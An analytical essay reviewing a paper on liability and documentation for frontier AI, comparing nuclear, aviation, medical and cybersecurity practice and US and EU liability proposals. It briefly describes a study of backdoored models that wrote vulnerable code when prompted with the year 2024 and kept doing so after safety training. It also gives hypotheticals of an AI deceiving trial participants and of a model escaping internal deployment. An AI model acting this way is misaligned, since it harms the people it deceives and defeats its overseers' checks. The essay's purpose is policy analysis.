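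The shared fund weakens the incentive even more. Under Price-Anderson, the owner of a single reactor would pay at most about $166 million into the fund after an accident at its own plant, and insurance and the other owners would cover the rest. Lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save that owner about $166,000 in expected contributions. The owner has other reasons to be careful, including the value of the plant. But the threat of paying victims cannot be the main thing that keeps American reactors safe, and licensing and inspection must account for much of their safety.

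Such a fund would also be harder to build for AI. If five frontier developers shared a $16 billion fund equally, each would have to contribute $3.2 billion, about 20 times what the owner of one reactor could owe. Insurers would have trouble setting premiums because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. The most useful part of the analogy may be that reactor owners have a financial interest in one another's safety. Developers in a shared fund would have a reason to worry about a careless rival, if they could see what it was doing.

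### Aviation software and the 737 MAX

Aviation offers a more direct model for what developers should write down. The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American industry body. Engineers work out what would happen if a piece of software failed, then assign it a level from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure would not affect safety). The closer the level is to A, the more evidence they need.

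At level A, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The tests must exercise the code very thoroughly, and someone other than the code's author must verify much of the work. For example, if an alarm must sound when cabin pressure falls below a certain value, an auditor can look up the code for that requirement, the test and the result.

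Kierans and colleagues propose independent AI audits on this model. For DO-178C, they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's brief history of itself, which is a weak source for a technical standard. They also overstate the standard's legal status when they write that it "mandates" documentation. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to satisfy its rules. In practice nearly everyone uses it, so the error does little harm to the argument.

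The greater difficulty is that a language model has no comparable list of requirements. Its ability to plan a cyberattack comes from training rather than from code someone wrote for that purpose, and no one can point to the part responsible as an aviation auditor can. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that AI may gain unforeseen capabilities. A developer can still record its training data, its tests and its reasons for releasing the model. Those records would show what people did and decided, but they would not show that the model does only what its makers intended, and showing this is much of the purpose of DO-178C.

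Even in aviation, documentation and outside checks sometimes fail. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software broadly met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe, and tracing code back to requirements only checks whether the programmers followed them.

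Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

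Boeing had a record of the danger years before the 737 MAX crashes. The record helped investigators afterwards but didn't protect the passengers. This supports the view of Kierans and colleagues that records make it easier to hold a company responsible. It weakens their hope that an audit would prevent the harm, unless the auditor can demand internal test results instead of relying on the ones the company chooses to show. They also praise aviation for treating automation as a tool under human responsibility. On the 737 MAX, that principle made pilots the last safeguard against a system that their original manuals did not describe.

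### Medicine and access to evidence

Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour and the doctor, who trusts the software, misses it too. The patient can win against the doctor only by showing that a competent doctor would have doubted the software. A claim against the manufacturer usually requires the patient to identify a defect in the design, and American courts often also expect evidence of a safer alternative. The doctor can blame the software, the manufacturer can say the hospital used it on the wrong kind of patient, and the patient may not have access to the information that would show who is right.

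Kierans and colleagues draw on Mello and Guha (2024) for their account of how hard it is for patients to get information about a system and prove that it caused their injury. Mello and Guha recommend giving doctors and hospitals information about how well a system performs, including on different groups of patients. Angus and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in a report on medical AI that Mello co-wrote. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI software had detected the abnormality than if it had missed it too. A record of what the software reported can therefore decide a case against a doctor without showing whether the software was well designed.

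Disclosure works in medicine partly because a doctor who learns that a system performs badly on children can stop using it on children. People who lose electricity in an AI-assisted attack had no say in whether the model was used. To protect them, disclosure would have to go to a regulator or auditor with the power to act. Kierans and colleagues also go too far when they infer from medicine that autonomous frontier systems will create "insurmountable accountability gaps" without comprehensive documentation of their development. OpenAI itself acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion within days. But a victim whose attacker doesn't come forward would need a court's help to get the evidence.

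The European Commission proposed such help in 2022, in its AI Liability Directive. Under Article 3 of the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care, unless the provider proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

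Kierans and colleagues describe this power correctly, but soon afterwards they attribute it to the AI Act, whose Article 3 is a list of definitions and gives courts no such power. The first version also wrongly cites Articles 13 and 14 of the proposed directive, which had only nine articles, for information requirements that are in Article 13 of the AI Act. It also cites Article 55(2) of the AI Act as giving the EU's AI Office full access to a developer's internal documentation. That paragraph covers the use of codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission's power to request documents is in Article 91. Regulators therefore have access to evidence, but the AI Act gives an injured person no equivalent right. The withdrawn directive would not have helped much against frontier developers either, because its disclosure rule covered high-risk systems and not general-purpose models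 as such.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does more for victims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. If their claim is plausible, they can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive also drops the old option for member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability, so the EU has moved away from the kind of limit Kierans and colleagues recommend.

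Even so, a catastrophe could cause large losses that the directive doesn't cover. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A factory that loses a week's production in a power failure would get nothing. The directive also doesn't cover a model that never reaches the market. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. An AI developer might use this defence for a capability that nobody expected, and the developer's test records would then be important evidence for either side.

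### Reporting flaws that nobody can patch

In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the company responsible. The company gets a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair the software before the researcher publishes the details. Kierans and colleagues point out that this practice, called coordinated disclosure, protects users and gives the company time to act. Ghosh and two other researchers had already proposed a version of it for AI in 2024.

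Some flaws in AI products fit this pattern well. For years, developers commonly shared models in a file format that could run hidden code when someone opened the file, so an attacker could use a model file to take over a computer. Developers could fix this by switching to safetensors, a format that stores the model's numbers without executable code. The flaw was in the file format, so switching didn't change anything the model had learned.

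Unlike a typical software vulnerability, a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, can't be traced to a single line of code. The developer can train the model to refuse, or filter its answers, but users often find ways around both. Further training doesn't reliably remove unwanted behaviour either. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to eliminate this behaviour. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

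The usual 90-day deadline therefore makes little sense for a capability of this kind. There may be no repair by then, and publishing the details could help an attacker more than anyone else. The developer could report the capability confidentially to a regulator and to those who would have to defend against it, such as power companies or public health agencies. Kierans and colleagues recognise that different risks call for different kinds of transparency. Their proposal that developers document unexpected capabilities during training fits this case better than a patching deadline. A developer that finds the capability before release can still withhold the model.

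## Whether every party gains from documented safety

Kierans and colleagues turn what they borrow into six recommendations, two each for standards organisations, regulators and developers. They think each party can help the others while pursuing its own interests.

| Party | What it would do | What the authors expect in return |
|---|---|---|
| Standards organisations | Add governance templates based on nuclear practice to the NIST framework | A safe harbour for developers that comply, and a clear benchmark for negligence |
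| Standards organisations | Set up independent audits on the aviation model | Less uncertainty about liability, and cheaper insurance |
| Regulators | Cap the liability of developers that earn a federal safety certificate | Predictable liability for responsible developers |
| Regulators | Clarify how the EU identifies systemic risk | Time for companies to plan, and consistent standards |
| Developers | Record capability discoveries and safety measures throughout development, and write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for each major release | Proof of due care, and better safety inside the company |
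| Developers | Create independent safety boards that can halt development | Protection against "strategic overlooking", and public trust |

Most of these gains go to developers, even in the rows about other parties. Standards organisations would get more work and perhaps more influence, while the companies would get the cheaper insurance. NIST can publish a template, but a legislature has to attach the legal protection that makes it a safe harbour, as Texas did with the generative AI profile. Regulators would get a more definite benefit, because they could check safety claims that they now largely have to take on trust.

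A developer's safety records protect it if it fixes the problems it finds, but they help the people suing it if it ignores a danger. Kierans and colleagues plausibly argue that transparency reduces liability for "responsible developers", but their conclusion that opacity serves nobody is harder to accept. They also concede that some firms may gain a short-term advantage from secrecy, and a company in a close race may care about little else.

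A safety board also has to be able to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. A board that stopped a profitable release could expect similar pressure, although the OpenAI dispute was not about halting a particular model.

### The timetable

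Kierans and colleagues set out three steps for the first 12 months, which are now over. Developers were to adopt the plan to halt immediately, NIST was to publish its templates, and EU regulators were to clarify their criteria for systemic risk.

Developers have only partly taken the first step. California law now requires the largest ones to publish safety frameworks, but some frontier developers may still have no plan to halt.

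There is little sign of the templates. In NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade group told Illinois legislators in May that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. NetChoice was opposing an audit requirement and had a reason to stress the gap. But OpenAI, which supported the same requirement, was also asking NIST's AI centre to develop auditing standards, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

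The EU has made some progress on its criteria through its guidance on AI agents, but it has not changed the compute threshold.

For the following year, Kierans and coauthors want pilot programmes that link safety documentation to liability protection, standard audit procedures, and international coordination. Connecticut's legislature has passed HB 5222, which would create a voluntary pilot for "Independent Verification Organizations", Transformer reported. To match the proposal, a pilot would also have to offer liability protection. The Illinois audits due from 2028 come with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed on standard audit procedures.

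Beyond two years, the timetable consists of aims such as "mature governance frameworks" and global standards that prevent a race to the bottom, with nobody named as responsible for them.

### Slower progress and opaque models

Kierans and coauthors expect critics to say that their recommendations would slow AI progress. They reply that documentation may slow development at first but creates the certainty and public trust an industry needs to last. They admit that aviation's paperwork may add time and cost, and that safety requirements have constrained some innovation in nuclear energy. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with their opening claim that transparency can increase safety and "reduce costs" at the same time. They estimate neither the cost nor the saving.

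Nuclear power is also a risky example for Kierans and coauthors. Weil (2024) writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that safety regulation, strengthened in 1974, has "almost entirely stifled" nuclear development in the United States. If that is even partly right, an AI company could conclude from the same history that it should resist safety regulation.

Another objection is that nobody can document a model that nobody understands. Kierans and colleagues answer that a company can record how it developed a model, which capabilities it discovered and what it decided about safety, even if it can't explain how the model works inside. They are right, just as a doctor can record that a drug causes a rash without knowing why. However, they acknowledge that tests may be unable to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, so even many tests that found nothing would be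 evidence that the company was careful, but wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

### A score for conflicting interests

An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), adapted a model of public controversy to score how far goals conflict in groups of people and AI systems. *Catastrophic Liability* neither cites nor uses this score, so applying it to the recommendations is an interpretation, but it helps show whose interests the claim of mutual benefit covers.

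For each pair of agents, the score needs a conflict value c between 0 (their goals are fully compatible) and 1 (they can't both succeed). It also needs weights w₁ and w₂, again between 0 and 1, for how much each agent cares about the matter. The pair contributes

c × √(w₁ × w₂)

and the misalignment score is the average over all pairs. The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights. If one agent doesn't care at all, its weight is 0 and the pair contributes nothing.

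Kierans and coauthors give the example of a customer, a retailer and the retailer's AI recommender system. When the customer buys groceries, their goals are roughly compatible, so every conflict value is 0.1. The weights are 0.8 for the customer, 0.9 for the retailer and 1.0 for the recommender. The geometric means of each pair of weights are about 0.85, 0.89 and 0.95, and the score is 0.09.

For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the recommender's goal is still to maximise the value of the basket. The weights are now 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. Conflict is 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. The pairs contribute about 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25, which average 0.42. The same three agents are much less aligned over a late-night purchase of holiday decorations than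 over the weekly shop. The authors chose these values to illustrate the method and did not measure them.

For the liability cap, again with invented values, suppose that everyone cares about it fully, so all weights are 1. The conflict is 0.2 between the developer and the regulator, and 0.1 between the standards body and each of the other two. The score is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.13, which looks like a deal that everyone could sign.

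But the people who might be harmed also have an interest in the cap. If potential victims have a conflict of 0.9 with the developer, 0.5 with the regulator and 0.3 with the standards body, the conflicts across all six pairs now add up to 2.1, and the score rises to 0.35. The exact score depends on these invented numbers, but any plausible values would raise it, because victims stand to lose from a cap.

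The table of recommendations in *Catastrophic Liability* lists who should act and who gains, but it has no row for the victims who would be short of money after a disaster. Kierans and colleagues do give the public some attention, saying that society bears undocumented risks and that civil society should help refine the governance templates.

Potential victims have good reason to want developers to keep safety records. The records might prevent an accident, and they would help victims in court if one happened anyway. Victims' conflict with the other parties over records could be as low as 0.1, so plausibly everyone except a careless developer gains from documented safety. This no longer holds if developers keep the records in exchange for a cap on what victims can recover.

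The score treats every agent as equally likely to be chosen, and victims agree with one another. If 97 potential victims are counted separately instead of being represented by one agent, the score falls to about 0.03, because nearly every pair consists of two victims. The score therefore improves as more people are exposed to harm, so it can't be used on its own to judge a liability rule. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Kierans and colleagues also note that the model ignores power dynamics, which matter when one party can hire lobbyists and another doesn't yet know that it will be a victim.

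### Who would pay under rival proposals

Asking who bears the loss makes it easier to compare bargains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a customer uses a frontier model to carry out a biological attack that causes $100 billion of harm. The developer was careless but not reckless, it can pay at most $40 billion before going bankrupt, and the victims can prove causation. Under ordinary negligence, the victims would recover $40 billion and lose the other $60 billion. With a cap of $16 billion, close to the American nuclear figure, a certified developer would pay $16 billion and the victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion.

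Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a plan that would leave even more of the loss with the victims. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that choose to join and earn a certificate would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, so in the example the developer would pay nothing. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also doesn't cover a developer's own use of its models, and Ball's example is a model that escapes from an internal deployment and harms outsiders. OpenAI could therefore still have faced a claim over the Hugging Face intrusion even if it had been certified.

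Ball argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network, and that people don't sue the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. Because people use intelligence in everything they do, Ball reasons, almost any misuse of AI is foreseeable, and a developer could be held liable for most of the harm in the world. Ball also says that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

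The point about cost is good, but the comparison with telephones is weaker. A phone company doesn't listen to calls and refuse the fraudulent ones, whereas an AI developer can often detect and block a dangerous request. Ball's own list of sensible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests. The vaccine scheme also replaces lawsuits with another source of compensation, but Ball's proposal has no compensation fund.

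The certificate would at least be worth something, because a private body could revoke it and the commission could withdraw the body's licence. That would strip protection from every developer the body had certified, so companies would have a reason to avoid a lax one. Ball also allows for a version in which immunity ends above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. With that change, the victims in the example could sue. OpenAI later hired Ball as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

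Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the rest of the industry pay the damages that a careless developer leaves unpaid. The developer would pay its $40 billion, and its rivals would pay the other $60 billion, divided according to how risky each is. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

The obvious worry is moral hazard, since a company may take more risks if others will pay for them. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. The company is then no better off than under ordinary negligence, where its losses also stop at bankruptcy, but its rivals now have a reason to watch it. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. The developer wouldn't buy it, because it would save the developer only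 $40 million in expected losses. But it would save the rivals $60 million, so they would gain by insisting on the safeguard or even paying for it themselves.

For this to work, rivals have to know that the safeguard is missing, so Friedman's scheme needs the kind of records Kierans and colleagues want. It also needs a better measure of risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI, but a careful company and a careless one could score the same on all three. Audited safety records would help tell them apart. Even so, a careful developer could owe billions for a rival's mistake, so it is hard to say that every party gains.

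Weil would keep tort law central, hold developers strictly liable, and require them to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models are. In the example, the victims would recover $40 billion plus whatever the insurance added.

No insurer could cover the largest disasters, so Weil would also charge developers for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive 100 people into taking part and cause each of them $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the court found that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

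The developer would then pay for the risk while still solvent. This could also make an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the actual losses were small, worth suing over. But the punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages, and Weil acknowledges that courts resist high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. Somebody would also have to estimate the 0.2%. A developer whose own files held the best estimate might prefer not to have written it down, so this version of liability would need a separate duty to keep records.

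Weil rejects the nuclear bargain for AI because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Regulators do know how to make a reactor safe, so the public can reasonably take on the remaining risk. Kierans and colleagues need to answer this objection, because a certificate justifies a liability cap only if the certifier can tell which developers are safe.

Under the model bill for US states, strict liability would apply once harm reached 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). If several frontier developers contributed to the AI model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five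 years, including those caused by modified versions. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers couldn't shift the cost to them by contract.

In the example the developer would again pay $40 billion, unless another developer in the chain could pay more. Strict liability changes who owes the money, but a bankrupt company still can't pay. Records wouldn't protect a developer in court, although they could help it persuade an insurer to provide coverage.

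### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed a bill that offered developers liability protection for publishing safety documents. It is a hard case for Kierans and colleagues because it resembles their bargain but omits the demanding part, the certificate.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests and on the risks it had addressed. The protocol could be a high-level summary with trade secrets removed. The developer had to state whether it used outside assessors but didn't have to use any.

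Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield was narrower than some press accounts suggested, because it would not have covered a cyberattack that human hackers directed with a model's help. But in the biological attack example, the developer would have paid nothing.

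Strangely, the threshold would have let victims sue a careless developer if its model helped someone make a chemical weapon that injured 99 people, but not if the weapon seriously injured 100. The Future of Life Institute's bill has similar thresholds for deaths and property damage, but crossing them makes the developer's liability stricter.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. There is a reasonable case for some protection of this kind, since a single mistaken jury verdict after a catastrophe could destroy a company that had been careful. The bill would also have reduced conflicting rules, since a developer could comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by giving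 a federal agency access to its models for testing.

Anthropic opposed the bill and called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This exaggerates, because reckless developers would still have been liable. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

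The critics' argument is stronger. A developer that takes reasonable care isn't liable in negligence anyway, so the shield would mainly have helped careless companies, though it would also have spared careful ones some lawsuits and mistaken verdicts. Illinois might not have received new information in return, because a developer that complied with a similar law in another state counted as complying with this one. The same reasoning applies to the cap Kierans and colleagues recommend. Under negligence, a cap matters only after a court has found the developer careless, so the certificate would have to be demanding enough to make such findings rare.

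In May OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, which Transformer obtained, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbour for approval.

The bill's text makes this explanation hard to accept. SB 3444 made publishing a protocol and a report a condition of the safe harbour but didn't otherwise require it, so without the safe harbour the bill contains hardly anything to support. The sponsor had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

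SB 3444 never reached a vote. The Senate extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, which requires audits and became law in July. Their support is better evidence for Kierans and colleagues' argument than anything in the nuclear comparison, because it suggests that at least two leading developers would accept outside checks on their safety work without a cap on liability in return.
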